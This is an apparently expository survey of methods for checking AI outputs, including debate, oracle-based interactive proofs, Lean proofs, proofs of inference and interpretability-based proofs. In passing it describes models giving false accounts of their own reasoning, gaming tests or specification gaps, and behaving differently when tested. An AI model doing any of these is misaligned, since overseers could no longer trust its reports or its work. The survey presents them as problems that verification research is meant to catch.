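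Suppose that exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, which averages to zero. She would have to know more than Bob about where the flaw is to gain on average.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that, on average over the questions, Alice can't distinguish from the truth. Bob needs an amount of computation comparable to Alice's as long as she makes only a few subclaims at a time. His computation grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split, and for *q* = 10 this factor is about a billion.

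An honest prover with a true claim must also be able to answer every question she raises, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability *p*, the conclusion of a *ρ*-stable argument is wrong with probability at most *ρp*. For example, if two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, a quarter of these favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. But if a conclusion needs all *q* of its subclaims, as in many mathematical proofs, *ρ* is *q*, because the argument fails if any one of them is wrong.

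This condition is demanding. The protocol saves much work compared with writing out the full argument only if *ρ* is much smaller than *q*. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks with every level of the debate, to 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) for *d* levels. With *ρ* = 4 and ten levels, the reward is about one four-millionth, and Bob's probabilities have to be accurate enough to keep Alice's undeserved gains below that. If every available argument for a true claim is unstable, the honest prover loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for safety, since the protocol can't distinguish true from false claims when the arguments are unstable. In July 2026 they published a corrected version of the paper because a faulty definition of stability had caused an error in the original main theorem.

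### When human judgment is one of the steps

Some steps in both of these protocols consist of asking a person a question. Theorists represent the person as an oracle, a function that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. A database or a search engine can also be an oracle. A result relativizes if it holds for every oracle.

The most famous theorem about interactive proofs shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. This matches what debate can do, without requiring a truthful opponent. But the theorem does not relativize. Its proof turns every step of the calculation into equations, and nobody can write equations for a lawyer's opinion of a contract clause. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites the view of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs must relativize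 to be relevant to AI safety. Guan and colleagues also support this requirement, on the grounds that nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do.

Debate does relativize, because the second debater can point to the one question that the oracle needs to answer. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve each of its 10,000 clauses, and one clause is bad. An honest opponent names the clause, and the lawyer reads it. Without an opponent, a verifier who asks the lawyer about 100 random clauses has a 99 percent chance of missing the bad one. Earlier work cited in *How to Avoid Debate* proves that no single-prover protocol can be efficient for all computations that use an oracle.

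### Computations that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues still want to do without the second debater. They doubt an overseer can assume that one of the two models is truthful, that both are equally capable, and that they have a reason to oppose each other. Instead, they require the computation to be robust, meaning that its output stays the same even if a small share *e* of the oracle's answers are wrong.

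The drug review is robust, because the majority stays the same as long as fewer than a sixth of the verdicts change. One wrong answer can change the result of the contract review, so it is not robust. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would mean little. They suggest that asking several people each question and taking the majority answer could make a task robust. This protects against occasional mistakes, but it would hardly help with the contract, because even with five lawyers per clause, three wrong answers out of 50,000 could still hide the bad clause.

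For a robust computation, the prover lists every question to the oracle along with its answer. If the claimed output is false, more than a fraction *e* of the answers must be wrong, so the verifier can expect to find a wrong one by asking the oracle a few of the questions at random. This is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the prover could then change parts of the list to suit the entries the verifier checks. To prevent this, the prover must first send a checksum of each part, a short code that would reveal later changes.

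The number of oracle queries grows with *d*/*e*, where *d* is the number of layers of questions that depend on earlier ones, and the verifier's running time still depends on the size of the computation. Another version is faster and needs about 1/*e* queries, but it relies on cryptography, so it holds only against provers with limited computation. A third protocol needs one query and no robustness, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial. A suitably encoded database can meet this condition, but there is no reason to expect human judgment to meet it.

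### Returning the model to an earlier state

Guan and colleagues reduce the verifier's work further by restoring the model that acts as prover to a saved state. The prover first carries out the whole computation, including an answer to every oracle question, and fixes a record of it. The record is written in an error-correcting code, which makes any two valid records differ in many places, so the verifier can check the ordinary steps by reading a few symbols. Before each question about the record, the verifier returns the prover to the moment when it fixed the record, so the prover can't adapt its answer to the other questions. Other proof systems prevent such adaptation with cryptography or with a second prover that can't communicate with the first.

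The verifier still has to check the recorded oracle answers, which it does by picking some at random and asking the oracle the same questions. If the claimed output is false, more than a share *e* of the recorded answers are wrong. By the calculation that gave 299 runs for the decision rule, about 1.8/*e* checks bring the probability of missing every wrong answer below one in six. Errors in the other parts of the protocol add at most a sixth, so a single run accepts a false output with probability at most one third. Repeated runs lower this quickly. The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the computation.

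In the team's experiment, the oracle was a small image classifier that predicts a handwritten digit from six of the image's pixels. The prover claimed that the classifier outputs a certain digit for most of a set of random six-pixel views of an image. The researchers used between 2⁸ (256) and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) views and limited the chance of accepting a false claim to about one in a trillion. The verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries at every size, because the share of answers that could change without affecting the result stayed at around 31 percent. If the computation had tolerated only 1 percent of wrong answers, the same calculation would have required about 2,800 queries.

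For small computations, checking took longer than computing the result directly. Checking became faster at about seven million views, and at the largest size it took 1.9 milliseconds instead of 16. The researchers had computed the oracle answers in advance for these timings. If every answer required a run of a large model or a person's judgment, checking would become faster than direct computation at a much smaller size. At the largest sizes, the prover needed about 60 times as long as direct computation.

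The experiment doesn't show that the verifier needed a prover. The claim was about how often a model gives a certain output, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views itself. A prover is needed when the computation processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier answers, and the experiment included no such cases. The team also selected images with a fairly clear majority.

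Robustness may be hard to achieve in practice. Suppose an expert reviews 500 pages of a company's records one by one, and only one page shows a breach of the law. One wrong answer then changes the result, and spot checks don't reduce the verifier's work. The verifier also has to know *e* in advance to decide how many checks to make. Guan and colleagues could calculate it for their majority votes, but it is unclear how anyone would do so for a long review of company records.

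The method also requires full control of the model's state. The verifier has to save and restore the source of the model's random choices and rule out any outside memory that survives a restore. An overseer who runs the model on her own machine can do this, but a customer who uses it through a company's website can't. The efficiency figures leave out the work of saving and restoring, although a real model's state would have to be copied repeatedly.

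### A person as the verifier

In the theory so far, the verifier works like a program that makes no mistakes, and people serve as the oracle whose judgments define the right answer. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the verifier is instead a person who questions a single model and sometimes makes mistakes when carrying out a check. Whether the claim is true doesn't depend on what this person thinks, as with the claim that the conference schedule contains no conflicts.

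The person accepts or rejects the claim by keeping a tally, which starts at 1. Let *q* be the highest probability with which a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and let *c* be the lowest probability with which the person executes a check correctly. A false claim then passes a check with a probability of at most

*r* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Each passed check multiplies the tally by 1/*r*. The person accepts the claim once the tally reaches 1/*d*, and rejects it if a check fails or time for questions runs out. Zhang and colleagues prove that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most *d*, whatever answers the model gives. If a true claim needs *n* checks and the model answers each question adequately with probability at least *a*, the person accepts it with probability at least (*ac*)^*n*.

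This works only if *q* holds however the model answers and *c* holds even if the model tries to confuse the person. Questions asked only for clarification don't count toward the tally. The person can follow up on suspicious entries, but each round must keep a fixed chance of being a random check, because follow-up questions have no known chance of exposing an error.

These conditions are hard to meet for the schedule. With 50 requirements, *c* = 0.9 and *d* = 5 percent, the organiser needs 165 passed checks. Even if the model always answers adequately, the guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes them all is about three in a hundred million. With *c* = 0.999, she needs 149 checks, and the chance rises to 86 percent. Checking all 50 requirements once would be less work. Random checks are inefficient here because a schedule can be wrong in just one place.

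Random checks work much better for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). To check a claim that AB = C, the verifier can multiply both sides by the same random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, even if only one entry is wrong. For two 100-by-100 matrices, the test takes about 30,000 multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a million.

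Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with one direct multiplication by a person who spends the same total effort. Their targets are at most 5 percent false acceptances and 10 percent false rejections. The five tests meet both targets, with upper limits of 3.3 and 8.9 percent. Direct multiplication would be exact if the person made no mistakes, but its upper limit for false acceptances is 6.2 percent, which misses the target. These figures depend on assumptions about how demanding each task is for a person, and direct multiplication also meets both targets if it is half as demanding as they assumed. Zhang and colleagues used a second model in place of the person in their simulations, so they did not measure *c*.

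The organiser can also list all the requirements before she questions the model, so she knows how likely a random check is to expose a conflict. A long prose argument rarely comes with a complete list of points to check. Without such a list, or some other test with a known chance of exposing an error, a passed check doesn't raise confidence by a known amount.

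## Proofs that accompany an answer

A program can check every step of a formal proof instead of a sample, so the overseer doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Computer scientists worked out this division of labour in the 1990s to run programs from strangers safely.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes proof-carrying code, a way for an operating system's kernel, the part with full control of the machine, to safely run code from an outsider. The outsider must attach a formal proof that the code obeys a safety policy published by the kernel's designer. The kernel checks the proof once and can then run the code any number of times without further checks.

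In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each user has an entry with a tag and a data field. A user's code may read that user's entry, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. Suppose the outsider's program reads the tag, stops if it is zero and otherwise writes to the data field. The kernel computes a logical formula from the program's instructions that is true only if the program obeys the policy. For this program, the formula amounts to "if the tag is not zero, the program may write to the data field", which follows directly from the policy. If the program didn't test the tag, the formula would be "the program may write to the data field", which can't be proved. Since the kernel computes the formula from the code it received, a proof about different code doesn't help the outsider. Someone who tampers with the code can escape detection only if the altered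 code is still safe.

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula writes that the receiver of a program needs to trust only a simple proof checker and its own safety policy. Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select network messages for an application. Checking a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than those protected in other ways. But the policy concerned memory access, so a filter that discarded every message could also have passed.

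The main practical difficulty was producing the proofs. Necula and Lee automated this for their filters, but not for programs in general. AI models can now do much of this work.

### Checking a proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, which means that people or models can write definitions, theorems and proofs in it precisely enough for a computer to check them. The proof of the loan refusal could look like this:

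```
def mustRefuse (income debts : Nat) : Prop :=
  100 * debts > 40 * income

theorem refusal : mustRefuse 2400 1080 := by
  unfold mustRefuse
  decide
```

The definition expresses the 40 percent limit in whole numbers, and the theorem applies that limit to the applicant's figures. The last two lines are the proof, which replaces "mustRefuse" with its definition and compares 108,000 with 96,000. The overseer only has to read the definition and the theorem.

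Commands such as "decide" are programs that build proofs, and some are very complicated. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that nobody has to trust them, because they must produce a proof in the basic language of Lean's kernel, the program that checks it. Lean's chief architect argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) that such a kernel should be a few thousand lines long, small enough for people to audit completely.

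An overseer has to take further precautions with a proof from an untrusted model, because the file might contain gaps, add convenient axioms or change the notation so that the theorem no longer means what it seems to mean. Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. It recommends writing the theorem in a separate, trusted file and using a tool called comparator. The tool builds the model's proof in isolation, confirms that the theorem and every definition behind it match the trusted file, and rejects any axioms the overseer hasn't permitted. It can also check the proof with several independently written kernels.

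Even then, the overseer relies on Lean's logic, on the tool, and on at least one kernel rejecting each false proof. In July 2026, according to Lean's release notes, the developers fixed a bug that could make the official kernel accept a proof of any theorem.

### Two very large proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* for any *n* above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer found a serious gap in an earlier version. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of the theorem in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic reports that the proof has 13 million lines and that the agents generated about six billion tokens to write it.

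Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* (2026) reports that people sometimes suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean code except the one-line statement of the theorem. Before AI agents tried to prove an intermediate statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written, which caught several false statements early. The finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and the tool comparator confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

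A check this large still takes a powerful computer. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who started a community project to formalise the theorem, writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own machine quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which could run the check.

Two months later, the company Axiom Math completed an even larger proof, this time of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing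 43.1 million lines of Lean.

The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables or missing conditions, but Axiom had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (2026) a problem in a published argument for this theorem, which they proved another way. The classification itself turned out to be correct. Experts had relied on these articles for decades, so the errors are good evidence that a proof checker can find flaws that careful readers miss.

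A proof can be checked without anybody understanding it. According to a 2026 presentation by Lean's developers, Peter Scholze still had small doubts about one of his theorems when a team led by Johan Commelin verified it. The team confirmed and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. This is an advantage for an overseer who only needs to know whether an answer is right, but she needs a different explanation if she wants to learn why it is right.

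### Programs that come with proofs

Models can also write software and prove theorems about it. De Moura describes an experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer on the Lean team, with zlib, a widely used data compression library. With little human guidance, Claude rewrote the library in Lean, ran the library's existing tests and then proved theorems about the new version. The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, for all data under one gigabyte and at every compression level. The size limit let Claude complete the proof and has no practical meaning.

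*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a programmer then tried to break the result. He deleted the theorems and documentation so that the code would not look verified, and had another Claude agent attack it with malformed input. In more than 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found a way to crash the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved any theorems. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

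Both faults lay outside the proofs. To know whether a theorem about a Lean program is true, an overseer has to trust only the kernel that checked it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that applying the theorem to the compiled program also requires trusting the compiler, so an overseer who runs the software has to trust both.

### A proof of the wrong thing

The zlib theorem is true of some useless programs too. Here is one:

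```
def compress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data

theorem roundTrip (data : ByteArray) :
    decompress (compress data) = data := rfl
```

Both functions return their input unchanged, so the original data always comes back. The proof is a single word, "rfl", because both sides of the equation are the same once Lean fills in the definitions. An engineer might ask for exactly this theorem, but this program never makes the data smaller. Claude's version also passed the original library's tests, so it is not a trick of this kind. A proof alone could rule out such tricks only if the specification (the formal statement of what the program must do) also required the output to follow the published zlib format.

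De Moura argues that a model can tailor its code to pass any fixed set of tests, whereas a proof can't be gamed. This is true of the statement the model proved, but a model under pressure to produce a proof could still exploit a gap between that statement and what the overseer wanted.

People notice some mistakes in a statement because the mistakes make it impossible to prove. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody could prove it. Mistakes that make a statement weaker than intended are more dangerous, because the proof still goes through, perhaps more easily than it should.

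Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families, and most of which are not yet in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition could easily leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. But the theorem might still be provable if a definition admitted extra groups.

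The theorem in the Lean file may also differ from the one in the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

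Overseers have less to read if they reuse definitions that experts have already checked, as Anthropic did by matching its theorem to Mathlib's. For software, de Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. The user and the model write it together, and the model then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. The user only has to understand the slow program, although any mistake in it carries over to the fast one.

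### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proofs far more widely, so that AI systems come with a proof of safety that others can check. This requires a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a procedure that proves that, if the model is right, the system meets the specification.

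Passing a test doesn't rule out rare failures, as with the loan model's decision rule, and a system that recognises the test may behave differently. A proof covers every situation in the world model and doesn't depend on the system's honesty. De Moura gives the example of an AI-written encryption library that passes every test but whose running time depends slightly on the secret key, so an attacker could learn about the key by timing it. An attempt to prove that the timing doesn't depend on the key would expose the flaw. The effort that proofs require used to be a strong argument against using them widely, but the 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has weakened it considerably.

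A specification can cover timing only if someone thinks to include it. If it covers only the encrypted output, a library that leaks information through its timing can still meet it. Similarly, zlib crashed in the part that no theorems covered.

A more basic objection is that most real tasks have no formal specification. *The Specification Spectrum* points out that anyone who wants to prove an AI-built system entirely correct must first write a flawless and complete description of what it should do. Nobody knows how to write one for giving good medical advice or treating loan applicants fairly. Such proofs also depend on a model of the world, which may be wrong. A proof that a delivery robot will always stop in time may assume a dry floor, and checking the proof won't reveal whether the floor is wet.

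Supporters can answer that a partial specification is often useful. Necula and Lee's policy covered only memory, yet it let a kernel run untrusted code without the risk that it would corrupt memory. An overseer could require a proof that a program written by a model never sends customer records outside the company, and use other methods to judge the rest of the model's work. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proof that the probability of harm stays below some limit, rather than requiring proof that harm is impossible.

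This is a good answer for software with clear boundaries, but a much weaker one for advice, fairness and other matters of judgment, where often nobody can specify what matters most. De Moura acknowledges that a specification for a medical device or an AI safety monitor also involves values. Publishing the specification in formal terms lets other people see and dispute the choice of values, though it doesn't settle whose values the specification should follow.

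### Models that prove single answers

A model can sometimes prove that a particular answer is right, even though proving that the model is always right is usually infeasible. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a model self-proving if it can usually convince a verifier of its correct answers through an interactive proof.

One task is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 462 and 1,071, the model answers 21 and adds the multipliers 7 and −3. The verifier confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 must also divide the left side of this equation, and therefore 21, so no common divisor is larger than 21. The verifier doesn't have to search for divisors or need any information about the model.

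The verifier is guaranteed to reject a wrong answer with high probability on every input, whatever the model does, while the model only has to succeed on most inputs of the kind it was trained for. A user can therefore use a passed proof to judge whether the answer in front of her is correct, which she can't do with a high accuracy score. But a failed proof doesn't show that the answer is wrong. If the model had given the correct answer, 21, with the wrong multipliers, the verifier would have rejected it.

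The method works only for tasks that have a suitable verifier, and writing one can be a large job. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, had a model write checking programs for 4,707 false mathematical conjectures, which they made by removing a condition from true theorems. A simple case would be "every prime number is odd", which omits the condition that the number is greater than 2. A model could refute it by offering 2, and the program would confirm that 2 is prime and not odd. A typical check took 0.13 seconds.

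These programs use shortcuts that might fail in other cases, so the team had a person with graduate training review 177 of the programs' decisions. The reviewer agreed with 97.7 percent of them. Two of the 101 counterexamples the programs accepted were invalid, although the team didn't trace any of the disagreements to a faulty program. An error rate of 2 percent may be acceptable for many purposes, but such programs don't provide the guarantee that a formal proof does.

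### Proving which model ran

The overseer's re-runs are of little use if a company can secretly switch models, for example to save money or to show auditors a fair model while using a biased one for customers. A cryptographic proof of inference can address this by showing that a particular model produced a given output from a given input.

The strongest such proofs cover every step of the computation. They are quick to check, but producing one typically takes at least a thousand times as much work as running the model. For a language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), one system takes about 15 minutes to produce a proof. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues reduce the time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small random part of the computation (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, 2026).

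In a neural network, each unit computes a number from the numbers in the layer before it, using fixed weights. The company first sends a checksum of all these numbers, so that it can't change them later. The overseer's program then picks a random unit in the last layer, requests its number and the numbers that feed into it, and recomputes the unit's number using the weights of the promised model. It repeats this for one of the units that fed into the first, and so on back to the input. The check passes if every number on the path is correct.

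The path matters because two models can match closely in their early layers and differ only in the later ones. When Anchuri and colleagues tried checking single units at random, the check could easily fall in an early layer and miss the difference. A path always includes the last layers, and it ends at the real input, which the company can't change. The overseer can check several paths, and if half of all paths contained an error, ten random ones would expose the switch with 99.9 percent probability.

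This method provides what the researchers call other-model soundness, which means it detects the use of a model whose behaviour differs substantially from that of the promised one. It doesn't guarantee that every number in the computation is right, and a company might go undetected if it used a model that behaves almost identically. The guarantee depends partly on experiments. In tests with an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, the check detected every model that behaved very differently. The researchers also tried and failed to forge records that combined a false output with the promised model's weights. But they only conjecture that such forgery is hard, so a cleverer forger might succeed.

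The overseer also needs a trustworthy record of the promised model's weights, and the check reveals some of the model's internal numbers, which a company may want to keep secret. Alternatively, if two companies run the same model and at least one is honest, a protocol similar to debate can establish which output is wrong when their outputs differ.

A proof of inference shows only which model produced an output. It could confirm that the lender's approved model refused the applicant, but the refusal might still violate the policy, and the model's stated reasons might still be false. But it would make re-runs more useful. If the lender has to prove which model produced both the original refusal and the response to the €3,000 application, the overseer knows that she is comparing two outputs of the same model.

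## Explanations drawn from inside the network

Even if the overseer knows which model ran, re-running it only shows her what it does with one more input. If she has the model's weights, she can also study how it arrives at its outputs by examining the network's internal workings, which is called interpretability. Researchers used interpretability to show that Claude's account of how it adds was false, which they could not have shown with re-runs.

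Researchers can misread a network too, so the overseer needs a way to check what they tell her. The effort is worthwhile only if she learns something she couldn't have learned more easily by running the model again.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

One way to check an explanation of a network is to see whether it makes a proof about the network shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this with a very small version of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. They trained 151 copies, each from a different random start, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the copies answered correctly for 99.92 percent of all possible sequences.

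The network has one attention head, a component that forms a weighted average of information from the four numbers. The researchers found that a number's weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, and that the head copies the numbers it attends to into the output. The output is therefore usually the largest number, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program calculates a figure from the network's weights, and the argument shows that, for any network of this design, the figure is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a network therefore guarantees it a minimum accuracy. The number of arithmetic operations the program performs measures the proof's length.

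The overseer doesn't have to trust the explanation that inspired the program. If the explanation is false and the network doesn't attend to larger numbers, the certified accuracy will probably be low, and she may have wasted her time. But the certified figure can't be higher than the network's true accuracy, because the argument holds for any weights.

The team wrote 102 of these proof strategies. The longest, brute force, requires no explanation of how the network works. It runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences to get the exact accuracy.

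The cubic proof uses the fact that the head forms a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than repeated copies of the worst one. The program therefore only has to consider the largest number, the last number (which the network handles differently) and one other, for a total of at most 64³ combinations, or about 262,000. The certified accuracy is a few points too low because the program counts a sequence as wrong if the network might fail on any of the simpler sequences related to it.

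The other 100 strategies are sub-cubic, so they don't go through every combination of three numbers. They rely on the rest of the explanation, for example that the weight a number receives hardly depends on the last number.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Certified accuracy | What it uses about the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% | Nothing |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | The head forms a weighted average |
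| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | The head also gives larger numbers more weight and copies them |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic one, but its guaranteed accuracy is another 25 points lower. That guarantee is still informative, since a network that always answered 63 would be right only 6 percent of the time.

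An overseer who only wants to know the accuracy could do better by sampling, since 299 correct answers in a row on random sequences would give a tighter bound than either of the shorter proofs. But a bound from a proof can't be wrong by chance, and the proofs also test the explanation.

### Why short proofs are weak

A proof must use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Some of the loss comes from adding up worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of a network adds 5 to the right answer's score when a certain number is small and subtracts 5 when it is large, while another part does the opposite. The two effects always cancel. But a proof that bounds each part separately must count −5 from both, or −10 in total. Gross and colleagues reduce such losses by moving the effect that depends on the shared number from one part to the other before finding the worst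 case. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof certifies only 34.9 percent.

Noise is harder to handle. The head's weights depend on a product of several matrices. In that product, the pattern that gives larger numbers more weight is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. The rest looks like noise and has little effect on the output. To save computation, a proof could replace each matrix with a simpler one before multiplying, but it would then have to assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way. When the team tried this, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof certified practically nothing.

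Ordinary sums have the same problem. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, they usually add up to about 10, but someone who can't explain why they cancel has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, short proofs would be even weaker for large models.

The certified accuracy can still help to grade explanations. Among proofs of the same type, it tended to be higher for the copies whose weights fitted the simple pattern more closely. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses this to compare explanations of how networks learn to combine the elements of a group, such as two rotations in a row. The paper turns two conflicting published explanations and a new one into proofs, and the new one gives tighter bounds with shorter proofs.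 Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend this method for judging any explanation of a network's mechanism, because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

Later work has extended the method to other parts of a network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) covers networks that do clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Earlier explanations had treated one type of layer as a black box. The paper explains how that layer works and supports the explanation with a formal proof.

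People had to write all these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activity in many layers of the original network as a sum of features, patterns that people can often recognise. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the resulting bound for the whole model is too loose to be useful, but the bounds within individual layers are informative.

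The proof is difficult largely because several features often affect the same neuron at once, and it has to allow for every way they might interact. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for such overlaps. With only the strongest feature kept at each neuron, these crosscoders retained about 60 percent of the layer's performance, compared with 10 percent for ordinary ones. The penalty makes the explanation easier to check, but nobody has yet used this method to prove anything useful about a complete language model.

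### Circuits that hold for more than one input

Many explanations make the more modest claim that a small part of the network, called a circuit, is enough to produce a certain behaviour. To test this, researchers usually hold the rest of the network's activity constant and compare the circuit's outputs with the full network's on some sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace the samples with proofs and offer three kinds of guarantee.

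Input robustness means that the circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full network's for every input in a neighbourhood, such as all images whose pixels differ only slightly from a given image's. Patching robustness means that the circuit's output stays close to the full network's when the rest of the network is replaced with any constant values it could take on inputs from the neighbourhood. Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary.

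A circuit may not be minimal even if removing any single part breaks it. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network combines yes-or-no signals so that two copies of the same signal cancel out. One circuit has three parts, one that passes on the second input and two that both pass on the first. The two copies cancel, so the circuit outputs the second input, as the full network does. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one part at a time stops there, even though removing both would leave a single part that gives the same output. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem if it requires both kinds of robustness and certain other conditions hold, but finding the smallest possible circuit takes longer.

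To prove robustness, they join the circuit and the full network into one larger network and use existing verification software to show that the two outputs never differ by more than the limit. They applied this to small image classifiers, including ones for handwritten digits and traffic signs. The search for input-robust circuits took 3 to 50 minutes on average, depending on the dataset, while the usual sampling-based search took less than a third of a second. The search for circuits robust to patching took up to 90 minutes.

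Only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of the circuits found with samples stayed close to the full network throughout the neighbourhood, while all of the proven circuits did. The proven circuits were only slightly larger. For the handwritten digits, for example, they averaged 16 neurons instead of 13. This suggests that agreement on a few inputs is weak evidence for a circuit, even when the other inputs are almost identical.

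Verification software can't yet handle the largest models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method that works on GPT-2, an early language model whose small version has 124 million parameters. The method certifies which word an attention head attends to most. Earlier researchers had given the same label to two of GPT-2's heads, which both seemed to detect repeated words. In 60 sentences with a repeated name, one head behaved as described in all 60 and the other in 36. When the team allowed tiny changes to the numbers that represent the words, they could still certify the first head in all 60 sentences, but the second in only one.

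A failed certificate doesn't prove that the head would behave differently, because the calculation may overestimate the effect of the changes. The changes were also so small that even ones two to four times as large would cover only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different word, so a certificate for one sentence doesn't apply to any other. Certification took about 45 minutes per sample for a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. An overseer who wants to know how a model treats other loan applications would learn more by spending that time re-running the model.

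### Estimating rare failures without sampling

Re-runs are least useful for failures that are too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. The Alignment Research Center, which also funded the first work on compact proofs, hopes to use the network's structure to estimate how often such failures happen.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how understanding a model could reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a rare risk. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. Someone who understands the model and knows that the conditions are independent can multiply the three probabilities to get a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of catastrophe. Estimating this by waiting for catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three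 million in total.

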